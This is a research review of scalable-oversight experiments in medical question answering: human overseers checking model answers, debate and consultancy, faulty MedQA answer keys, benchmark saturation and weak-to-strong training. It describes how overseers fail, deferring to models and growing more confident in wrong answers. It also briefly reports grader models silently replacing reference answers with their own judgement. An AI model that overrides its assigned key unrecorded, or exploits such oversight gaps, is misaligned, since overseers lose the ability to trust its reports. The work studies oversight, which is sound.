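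Longer conversations with the model tended to end in worse answers, although Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining it helped. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared when Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model. It did not appear on QuALITY, where participants had too little time to read the story and so could rarely know the answer themselves.

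Recchia and colleagues think that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. For a rough estimate, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers. Guessing among four options on the rest would give a score of 55%. If the person instead copies the model on the rest, and the model gets 66% of those right (its best overall score in the experiment), the score rises to 40% + 0.6 × 66%, or about 80%. A person could therefore exceed the participants' 75% average without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

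The transcripts can't prove this happened, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if cross-examination helped a little. But the calculation shows that a team can beat both of its members without any real oversight. The team's advantage should shrink as models learn what people know and models don't.

### Laypeople and a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly alone. Both experiments covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Every question had two options, and the model was right on 75% of them. Participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

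In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered one question in each of four subjects after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, the 48 surgery questions came from the same textbook as those in CELS Surgery, and each was cut down to one right and one wrong option. So they were medical study questions, but not from MedQA. Each participant answered only one surgery question, so the experiment produced only 192 judgements about surgery, about four per question.

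Participants scored 55% before the chat and 71% after it, below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model. Half of them had first read a short argument from the model for each answer, a very simple form of debate. Those who read the arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Only the group that didn't read them did significantly worse than the model alone, but the experiment found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments.

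People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. It fits what Kenton and colleagues saw with weak models as judges.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat, so the participant could succeed by believing it. In another 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching errors this way is a kind of oversight, but it depends on the model contradicting itself, and a consistently wrong model would produce no contradictions for the participant to notice.

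The second experiment gave people much more time, with 106 UK freelancers working through 48 questions over several weeks. Except in Lojban, the team adapted the questions from existing materials in each field so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the exact text. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

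The research questions did not help. The group that had them scored 73%, and the control group scored 74%. The experiment could reliably detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it might have missed a much smaller one. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse. The quality of the research questions was probably part of the problem. For the 12 exam questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

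More worryingly, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after trying to check it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so their research was of some use, but oversight matters most when the answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

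This reasoning is understandable because a wrong argument about surgery contains many true statements, which a search will confirm. Participants in the second wave could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they still grew more confident in wrong answers.

Another ten people answered the questions with web search alone and averaged 73%, about the same as the other groups. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but GPT-4's answers may have pulled the scores of people who saw them towards its own 75%, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the strongest.

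Neither experiment establishes how well oversight works in medicine. The main results combine surgery with three other subjects, and each question had only two options. Recchia and colleagues also stress that they tested simple methods and that their findings provide little evidence about longer debates or expert judges.

### Debate and training

Most of the evidence on debate comes from outside medicine. Recchia and colleagues describe two studies, by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), in which judges reached more correct answers with debate than with consultancy. Both studies mainly used stories from QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. These studies can show how judges behave when the debaters know more than they do, but not whether a layperson could follow a debate about a patient.

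How debate compares with consultancy depends heavily on how the consultant's answer is chosen. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell as a result. Consultancy is much harder to beat when the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, because a judge who always agrees then scores 75%. With weak models as judges, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent advantage for debate over this open form of consultancy. Debate did better when the supervised model was wrong and worse when it was right.

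Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight protocol beat open consultancy. A medical debate experiment would therefore be most informative if it compared debate with open consultancy and reported results separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

The usual measure of success in weak-to-strong training is the performance gap recovered:

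(strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on the true answers − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on the answer key but 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the supervisor's labels have recovered half the gap. The answer key is used both to train the 90% model and to score the supervisor and both versions of the strong model. A model might learn to ignore random mistakes in its labels, but Clinician 1's mistakes were not random, since that doctor endorsed at least 54% of GPT-4's wrong answers. If the key was right about those questions, training GPT-4 on such labels would reward it for errors it already makes.

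In the confirmation bias project, Recchia and colleagues used MedQA only when they tried training a model on human work. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best web researchers had investigated questions. They then had it write similar investigations for 362 two-option questions, including the 222 retained from Adversarial MedQA, and answer with those investigations in view. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly. They also tried splitting answers into separate facts and checking each one by web search, but that did no better than direct questioning either.

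## When the answer key is wrong

On 97 of the Adversarial MedQA questions, neither doctor chose the answer marked correct, and the study could not determine whether the doctors or the answer key was wrong. Other research suggests that the share of faulty questions is small across a whole dataset but can be much larger among the questions that a strong model appears to get wrong, which are the ones oversight experiments need most.

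### How a key goes wrong

A question has a key error if its recorded answer is wrong, outdated or not the only defensible one, or if nobody can answer it as written. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran twelve language models on 3,076 medical questions and examined the ones every model missed. Some of their examples appear below, along with an invented case about blood pressure.

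- The question may depend on an image or a piece of data that the dataset lacks. One question that all twelve models missed refers to a figure, and its own text notes that the figure is missing.
- The key may simply be wrong. Someone may have recorded the wrong letter, as in NBME's example of a question keyed B when nearly all the strongest candidates chose C. Typing errors can also spoil the options. One MedMCQA question about a child's molar has an option that begins "All buccal cusp are fo same size> all lingual cusp".
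- Two answers may be defensible. One question has a pulse check as its key, while every model chose to assess the patient and call for help. Two of the options are also cut short, so it is hard to tell what the question writer meant.
- Guidance may have changed. Suppose a question asks how to classify a man whose blood pressure in the clinic averages 134/84. In 2010 the standard American answer was "prehypertension". Since 2017 the leading American guideline has called it stage 1 hypertension, so a key from 2010 would now be wrong.
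- Practice may differ between countries. British guidance sets the threshold for hypertension in the clinic at 140/90, so in Britain the same man does not have it. A British doctor who judged this question could give good advice by local standards and still lose the point.

If a question is missing a necessary figure, the best verdict is that nobody can tell which option is right, but the key still counts one as correct. If the key is outdated, a model can defend the keyed answer with genuine but old medical literature. An overseer who checks the current guideline and rejects that answer will then be marked wrong despite being right.

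### Rechecking MedQA with physicians

The most thorough check of MedQA's keys is in Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models. The team hired 18 primary care physicians in the United States to go through all 1,273 English test questions, with at least three physicians rating each one. The physicians worked in two steps:

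1. The physician saw the question and its four options, but not the key, and chose one or more options or none. The physician then reported whether the question referred to missing material, such as a figure or lab results, and whether having it would change the answer.
2. The physician saw the key and could change the answer.

Hiding the key at first matters because a physician who already knows the answer may not notice that a missing figure is needed to reach it. Revealing it later lets physicians correct their own mistakes. Saab and colleagues counted a final answer that still left out the keyed option as a vote for a label error, and a final answer that included more than one option as a vote that the question was ambiguous.

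To combine the votes, they drew three ratings at random for each question, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. When all three ratings had to agree, 3.8% of questions lacked information, another 2.9% had likely label errors and 0.7% were ambiguous. In total, 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, were unfit for use.

A "unanimous" committee does not necessarily mean that three physicians agreed, because the same rating could enter a committee more than once. If only one of three physicians objected to a key, there would be a 1 in 27 chance of that physician's rating filling all three places. Lone objectors therefore account for a small part of the percentages.

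Saab and colleagues then recalculated their best model's accuracy without the doubtful questions. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on their percentages, of how many of the model's 113 apparent mistakes were on the discarded questions.

| Questions removed | Share removed | Model's accuracy | Apparent mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.1% | 0 |
| Those a unanimous committee rejected | About 7% | 91.8% | About 16 |
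| Those a majority rejected | Up to 20.9% | 92.9% | About 42 |

With majority voting, the doubtful questions made up about a fifth of the total but more than a third of the model's mistakes. But the model still chose the keyed answer on over 80% of the questions removed. Many of those keys may have been right, or the missing details may not have mattered. Saab and colleagues found that removing questions with missing information or ambiguous answers did not significantly change accuracy, while removing label errors had the largest effect. They had also trained the model on MedQA's separate training questions, so it may have learned to predict which answer the question writers would choose, even when it was wrong.

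The physicians' judgements also have limits. They were generalists answering questions from many specialties, and they spent an average of just over four minutes on each. Any two physicians' answers overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterwards. Some physicians had presumably recognised their own mistakes, while others may have deferred to the key, and the data don't show how much of the increase came from each. Deference would hide some label errors, while gaps in the physicians' knowledge would make some correct labels look wrong. The 2.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a few generalists will firmly reject a MedQA key, but it isn't an exact error rate.

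### When the model and the key disagree

A few wrong keys in a hundred barely change a model's overall score. They matter much more to anyone studying the model's mistakes.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and 4% of keys are wrong, and that these errors are independent. The model is right and the key wrong on 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8% of questions. The model is wrong and the key right on 0.05 × 0.96 = 4.8%. Together these make up 8.6% of questions, and the key is at fault in 3.8 of every 8.6 disagreements, or about 44%. (On a further 0.2% of questions both are wrong, which is too few to change the result much.)

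In general, if the model's true accuracy is *a* and the share of wrong keys is *e*, the share of disagreements that are the key's fault is

*ae* / (*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)).

With 4% of keys wrong, this share rises steeply as models improve:

| Model's true accuracy | Disagreements with the key | Share that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31.6% | 9% |
| 80% | 22.4% | 14% |
| 90% | 13.2% | 27% |
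| 95% | 8.6% | 44% |
| 98% | 5.8% | 67% |

If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 96% is wrong as often as the key, and model errors and key errors contribute equally to the disagreements between them. The same dataset can therefore be good enough for studying a weak model's mistakes but poor for studying a strong model's.

The assumption of independence may not hold, and the Med-Gemini results suggest that it can overstate the problem. With 2.9% of keys wrong and a measured accuracy of 91.1%, the formula implies that about 30% of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the key. But only about 14% of the apparent mistakes were on questions that a unanimous committee rejected, for missing information or a label error. The share was lower because the model agreed with most of the keys that the physicians disputed. A model that has learned the same mistakes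 as the key will disagree with it less often, and so will a model trained on similar questions. The 44% is best read as a warning that a few wrong keys can account for many apparent mistakes, and researchers would have to check the actual share for each model and dataset.

### An audit of the questions that models miss

Nananukul and Kejriwal examined disagreements of this kind among newer models. Their 3,076 questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedBullets and PubMedQA. The last is a set of yes, no or maybe questions about the abstracts of medical papers, not an exam. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer.

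Such agreement could mean that the models were right and the key was wrong, that they had learned the same mistake from similar training data, or that the question had one very tempting distractor. Chance explains more of it in some datasets than in others. If twelve models chose at random among three wrong options, at least eight would agree about 6% of the time. For PubMedQA, which supplied 42 of the 107 questions and has only two wrong answers per question, the figure would be about 39%, so unanimity is stronger evidence there than agreement among only eight models.

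Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys of 612 questions. These were the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model answered correctly. The auditor saw each question, its options and its key, but not the models' answers, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then checked every key the auditor had flagged. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

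The auditor raised 136 flags, of which 125 stood:

| Question group | Audited | Flags upheld | Wrong | Outdated | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 94 questions on which most models agreed on an answer other than the key's, 59 remained flagged. In 45 of those cases, the reviewer's own answer matched the models'.

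The pattern fits the calculation, since the flags cluster where the models' answers differ from the key. But the auditor was also a model, and no physician checked its flags. It was probably trained on much of the same text as the twelve models, so it could share their mistakes and flag correct keys as wrong. The 60 control questions show that the auditor doesn't flag keys indiscriminately, but they don't rule out shared mistakes, because a model would be expected to accept keys that every other model accepts. Physicians judging the same questions without seeing the flags would provide better evidence. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the questions that all the models missed as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

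The auditor flagged 20% of the 612 questions, but most of the 612 were chosen because models had found them difficult, so that figure is a poor guide to the error rate in the four datasets. If all 125 flags were right, at least 4.1% of all 3,076 questions would be flawed, and the true share could be higher because most questions were not audited. Only 25 of the flags, or 0.8% of all the questions, were for wrong or outdated answers. The other 100 were for ambiguity or an equally good alternative, which are much more a matter of judgement.

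Only 17 of the 107 questions that every model missed were licensing exam questions, 12 from MedQA and five from MedBullets. Another 48 came from MedMCQA. The answer to a PubMedQA question can depend on a single word. One asks whether the Barthel index, which scores how well people manage daily activities, is "alone" an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

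Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points and barely changed their ranking. So the disputed keys mattered little for comparing the models' overall scores, but they affected more than half of the questions on which every model had been marked wrong.

Language models also correct keys without being asked. In many tests with free-text answers, a model grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers while grading. They describe this as both a benefit and an issue. In an oversight experiment it would be a serious issue, because the grader's opinion would replace the key on some questions, with no record of which ones.

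### How bad keys punish a good overseer

Researchers who collect a model's mistakes by comparing its answers with the key also collect the bad keys.

GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA in 2023, according to earlier results that Nananukul and Kejriwal list. If 4% of the keys were wrong and the errors were independent, the key would be wrong in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with it. In Adversarial MedQA, that would be about 65 of the 255 answers counted as wrong. This estimate is rough because the questions in that set may differ from the ones behind the 86.1%, but it suggests that some of the disputed questions had wrong keys. A set built in the same way from a stronger model's mistakes would probably have a larger share of wrong keys.

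If a researcher collects 100 apparent mistakes from the model that is right 95% of the time, with 4% of keys wrong, the model is actually right on about 44 of them. A perfect overseer would accept those 44 answers and reject the other 56. All 100 answers are wrong according to the key, so this overseer would score 56%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, and rejecting every answer would score 100%.

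Real improvements almost disappear on such a set. Suppose a new protocol raises the share of answers that overseers judge correctly from 70% to 80%, whether the model is right or wrong. Their score rises only from 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 30% = 52.4% to 0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 20% = 53.6%. Most experiments would be too small to detect that 1.2-point difference. Worse, a protocol that only made overseers more suspicious would appear to work very well.

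Adding questions that the model got right according to the key would stop an overseer who rejects every answer from scoring 100%, but it would not correct the other overseers' scores. Errors in the key distort scores much less in a random sample of questions. With the same model and keys, a perfect overseer would score about 96%, and one who accepted every answer would score about 91%. This difference is close to the true difference of five points, though the sample contains few real mistakes from which to measure it.

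In debate and assigned consultancy, the key also determines what the models argue. If the key is wrong, the experimenter tells the supposedly honest debater to defend a false answer and the supposedly dishonest one to defend a true answer. An overseer who follows the better argument then counts as deceived. If strong debaters are more persuasive when they defend the truth, as researchers hope, wrong keys will hide some of that advantage.

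In weak-to-strong training, the performance gap recovered can be less sensitive to errors in the answer key. If errors in the test key are independent of the models' answers, they shrink both differences in the formula by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. This no longer holds if the strong model has learned the key's mistakes, which could happen because the experimenter trains one version of it on answers from the same source.

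### What wrong labels do as rewards

The effect of wrong answers on training is harder to calculate, but Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in an experiment reported in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They studied MedCalc-Bench, which is not an exam dataset. Each question includes a patient note and asks for a medical score, such as HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of bleeding. The benchmark's makers produced the labels mostly by machine. GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and short programs calculated the result.

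Each stage of this process introduced errors. For one question, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein, and recorded an impossible value. For another, the program for calculating a coma score counted the same finding twice. A third question required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Ye and colleagues had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers without seeing the original labels. They kept a new label only when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and a fourth was very close. On this basis, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

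Three physicians on the team then worked out 50 answers without seeing either label. The new labels matched theirs in 37 cases and the original labels in 10. The team had picked these 50 cases because the two labels differed so much, so the original labels were more accurate across the whole dataset than in this sample.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model receives a reward when its answer matches the label and becomes more likely to give answers of that kind. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 cases with the same settings, but one received rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones.

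Both copies of the model began with 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%. Training on the original labels therefore still helped, but much less than training on the new ones.

Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that they caused the gap, but the gap's size is uncertain. The 13.5-point gap amounts to about seven of the 50 cases, and the team had chosen cases where the labels would matter most. On the 887 test cases with new labels, the gap was 8.7 points, but that comparison favours the second copy because the same procedure produced its training labels and the labels used to score it. Each of the 50 cases also had only one physician's answer. A larger model might respond differently.

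The advantage was only about one point on three related test sets (MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that bad labels on one medical task seriously reduce performance on others.

It also provides little evidence about the effect of MedQA's own key errors, which are much rarer than 27% and probably less regular. A faulty program makes the same mistake every time it runs, so a model can learn the mistake and earn rewards for repeating it. A wrong letter in an exam dataset gives the model no such pattern to learn. The mistakes of an overseer such as Clinician 1, who often sided with GPT-4 against the key, may be more like those of the faulty program.

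## What remains to oversee when models score near the ceiling

Even with a perfect answer key, an oversight experiment needs a model that makes mistakes, and the best models now make very few on MedQA. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so near the attainable maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation also makes some common measures of success misleading.

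### From 37% to 95% in six years

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, their best method searched medical textbooks for relevant passages and had a language model read them. It answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In 2022, Liévin, Hother and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* that Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code, scored 60.2%. They gave Codex five worked examples, had it reason through each question 100 times and took the most common answer. With one attempt per question, it scored 56.2%. In 2023, GPT-4 reached 86.1%, and Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted to medicine, reached 86.5%.

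MedQA scores have hardly moved since 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview got 96%. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) cites that result as a reason for building a harder test. Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), still had OpenAI's o1 in first place in April 2026, with 96.5%. Eight newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were within half a point of it, or about six questions on a test of 1,273. The leaderboard predates the flagship models of autumn 2026, but those could gain at most 3.5 points, and probably less because of faulty questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's database page *MedHELM MedQA* lists a 1,000-question version of the test as saturated.

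Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, which supplied the questions that every model missed, also has the most detailed recent scores. In late September 2026 they tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, then added two more models with published weights to make fourteen. Every model received the same prompt, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. The questions included all 1,273 in the MedQA test set, 1,000 from MedMCQA's validation set and 303 from MedBullets. These are some of the results:

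| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0% | 81.8% | 88.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 68.8% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4% | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

The top two models have the same 95% confidence interval on MedQA, 93.3% to 95.8%, and the intervals of the top four overlap on every dataset, so the order of these four means little. The best score is two points lower than o1's on the Vals AI leaderboard, but different prompts and settings could explain the gap.

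Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only MedQA, the licensing exam dataset, is saturated. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, and the best model on MedMCQA still got 16% of the answers wrong. Models may score higher on MedQA partly because they have memorised some of its questions.

The extra errors on MedMCQA are less useful for oversight experiments than their number suggests. The two leading models each got 162 of the 1,000 questions wrong, but all twelve models in the main comparison missed 48 of those, and these questions are the most likely to have faulty answer keys. Most MedMCQA questions also test a single fact, so they give debaters little to argue about. MedBullets questions are better suited, but there are far fewer of them. GPT-5.6 Luna got only 33 wrong, including five that all twelve models missed.

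### Where the "human expert" scores come from

Nananukul and Kejriwal compare the models with "human expert" scores of 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. The best models score 7.7 points above the expert figure on MedQA and 6.2 points below it on MedMCQA. However, neither expert figure seems to come from doctors answering the questions in these datasets.

Both figures appear in a table by Liévin and colleagues, and the 87% can be traced to the paper that introduced MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) states, without a source, that test-takers at the 95th percentile get around 87% on the USMLE. That figure describes how a very good candidate, who may still be a student, does on the exam itself. Liévin and colleagues apply it both to the USMLE questions in MMLU and to MedQA, although they found MedQA harder. Codex scored about 70%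 on the MMLU questions and 56% on MedQA. If people also find MedQA harder, the same candidate would score below 87% on it.

The 90% probably comes from Pal and colleagues, who write that "merit candidates" in the Indian entrance exams average 90% of the marks. They also cite no source, and later in the paper they call the figure "human performance". Merit candidates are presumably people who did well, so a high average is unsurprising. Marks may also differ from the share of correct answers, for instance if an exam deducts marks for wrong ones.

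Nananukul and Kejriwal call expert-level performance on MedQA a firm claim because the 7.7-point gap is well outside the confidence interval. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in the model's score. The best models probably beat most doctors on questions of this kind, but these figures don't show by how much.

The uncertainty matters for sandwiching, which requires experts who know more than the model. People who know less than the model are still easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues report that people without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5% across all of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Suitable experts are harder to find. If a model gets more questions right than a very good candidate, a doctor hired to check its answers will often be wrong when the two disagree. The answer key may then be the only available source more accurate than the model, which makes errors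 in the key harder to find and correct.

### An overseer who accepts everything

A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA gets 1,205 questions right and 68 wrong. An overseer who accepts every answer has the same accuracy as the model, so the deference baseline is also 94.7%, but that overseer catches none of the 68 mistakes.

Suppose the model is right with probability *m*, and the overseer accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The overseer's accuracy is

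*ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*).

It exceeds the deference baseline only if

(1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*) > *m* / (1 − *m*).

The overseer must be more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when the model is right 75% of the time, and more than about 18 times as likely when the model is right 94.7% of the time.

The doctors who judged single answers in Adversarial MedQA accepted about 92% of GPT-4's right answers and rejected 44% of its wrong ones, so they were between 5 and 6 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The next table applies those rates to the full MedQA test set and three generations of models.

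| Model | Wrong answers | Mistakes caught | Right answers rejected | Overseer's accuracy | Deference baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 2022 | 507 | 223 | 61 | 72.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 177 | 78 | 88 | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Best of fourteen, 2026 | 68 | 30 | 96 | 89.4% | 94.7% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row, but its result falls from nearly 13 points above the baseline to 5 points below it. These numbers are only illustrative, because doctors would probably accept more right answers on ordinary questions than on that unusually hard set, and a newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot than GPT-4's.

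The overseer in the last row catches 30 mistakes that would otherwise get through, but it also rejects 96 right answers, which gives it lower accuracy than having no overseer. A specialist who then reviewed the 126 rejected answers would find about one in four wrong, compared with one in 19 of all the answers. Whether this overseer is worth using depends on how much harm a missed mistake does and how much a second review costs. Readers can judge this only if experimenters report the share of wrong answers rejected separately from the share of right answers accepted.

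Separate reporting doesn't create more mistakes to study, though. If an overseer judges 68 wrong answers and catches half of them, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 12 percentage points. If two groups each judge all 68, with one verdict per answer, their detection rates would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Most experiments with people also use far fewer than 1,273 questions. Recchia and colleagues used 48 with freelancers, and a random sample of 48 from MedQA would contain only two or three mistakes by the best models. Recruiting more people to judge the same two or three mistakes would reveal little about how they handle other mistakes.

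Harder questions are one way to get more mistakes. Zuo and colleagues began with 37,543 questions from licensing exams, specialist board exams and other sources. They removed those that people found easy, and used eight language models to find the ones that were hard for AI. They dropped any question that one of the more basic models solved on all four attempts, and kept those that all the models got wrong. This filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, so licensed doctors reviewed the remaining questions and corrected most of the errors they found. The team deleted 223 more questions at that stage. The finished test, MedXpertQA, has 4,460 questions, and those without images have ten options each.

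### Performance gap recovered when the gap is narrow

In weak-to-strong training, the usual measure of success becomes unstable as the supervisor approaches the strong model's level. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this measure, the performance gap recovered. If *W* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *T* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and *C*, the ceiling, is its accuracy after training on the true answers, the formula is

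*P* = (*T* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on 22 language datasets, which they turned into questions with two possible answers. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models.

If GPT-OSS 20B, which scores 85.3% on MedQA, is the supervisor and the ceiling is 94.7%, the gap is 119 questions. Both scores come from prompting the models, so they only approximate what training would give. A strong model that learned from the supervisor's labels and scored 90.0% would get 60 more questions right than the supervisor, so *P* would be about 0.5. Another 12 right answers would raise it to 0.6.

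Chance can easily produce a difference of 12 questions. With 1,273 questions, the 95% margin of error for a score of 90% is about 1.6 points, or 21 questions. The supervisor's score and the ceiling have errors of their own. If the three errors are independent, with standard errors *s* for each score, the standard error of *P* is approximately

√(*s*<sub>T</sub>² + (1 − *P*)² *s*<sub>W</sub>² + *P*² *s*<sub>C</sub>²) / (*C* − *W*).

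The numerator depends mostly on the number of test questions, so halving the gap roughly doubles the error. The table shows the result for three supervisors, all with a ceiling of 94.7% and a true *P* of 0.5.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Gap in questions | 95% margin on *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 346 | ±0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 119 | ±0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 35 | ±0.6 |

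With GPT-OSS 20B as the supervisor, a measured ratio of 0.5 would mean the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, so a single experiment would reveal a difference between two training methods only if it were large. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the measurement would be almost useless. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gap would be nine questions, and the supervisor could score above the ceiling by chance, making the ratio meaningless.

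These margins are somewhat too wide, because all three models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. But the margins also leave out variation between training runs. Researchers who use the measure on MedQA should at least report the three scores behind it, so that readers can see how wide the gap was.

### Using weaker models on purpose

A test is saturated only for the models that do well on it, so researchers can keep using MedQA if they choose weaker ones. Recchia and colleagues made this argument for their own dataset, and Burns and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method works with any pair of weak and strong models. Using weaker models also makes experiments cheaper, since they don't require access to the most advanced models.

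The 2026 scores include plenty of pairs in which a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. Llama 3.1 8B could oversee GPT-OSS 20B, which scores 18 points higher and makes 187 mistakes on MedQA. It could also oversee Ministral 8B, which scores 10 points higher than Llama and makes 288 mistakes, more than four times as many as the best models. Errors in the answer key would also account for a smaller share of these mistakes than of the best models' mistakes.

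Researchers should choose models by score, because size predicts score poorly. The six smaller models in the main comparison ranged from 67.5% to 94.0% on MedQA, while the six larger ones were within six points of each other. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the smaller of its developer's two models but scored within half a point of the larger one, so an experiment with that pair would have almost no gap in knowledge to study.

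### Do results with weak pairs carry over?

Researchers run oversight experiments to learn how to supervise models stronger than any they test, but a protocol that works with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B may fail with stronger models.

Some evidence suggests that methods can carry over to stronger models. Burns and colleagues set GPT-4 and about half of their language datasets aside while developing their methods. One method encourages the strong model to be confident in its own answers, even when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. With it, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks, so the method worked with a stronger model than any used to develop it. But all the models were closely related, and the tasks had only two possible answers.

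The same study also contains reasons for doubt. No method worked well everywhere. Recovery was especially poor when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task much closer to real supervision than most of the others. Burns and colleagues also list two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem:

- A strong model may find it easy to imitate human errors, because it has read so much human writing. It may have learned much less about how a small model goes wrong, so it is less likely to copy a small model's errors.
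- The strong models had already read text written by people who could do the tasks. Knowledge that goes beyond any human's would not be in that text, and may be harder to draw out.

The second point applies strongly to licensing exams, since the textbooks that explain the answers are widely available.

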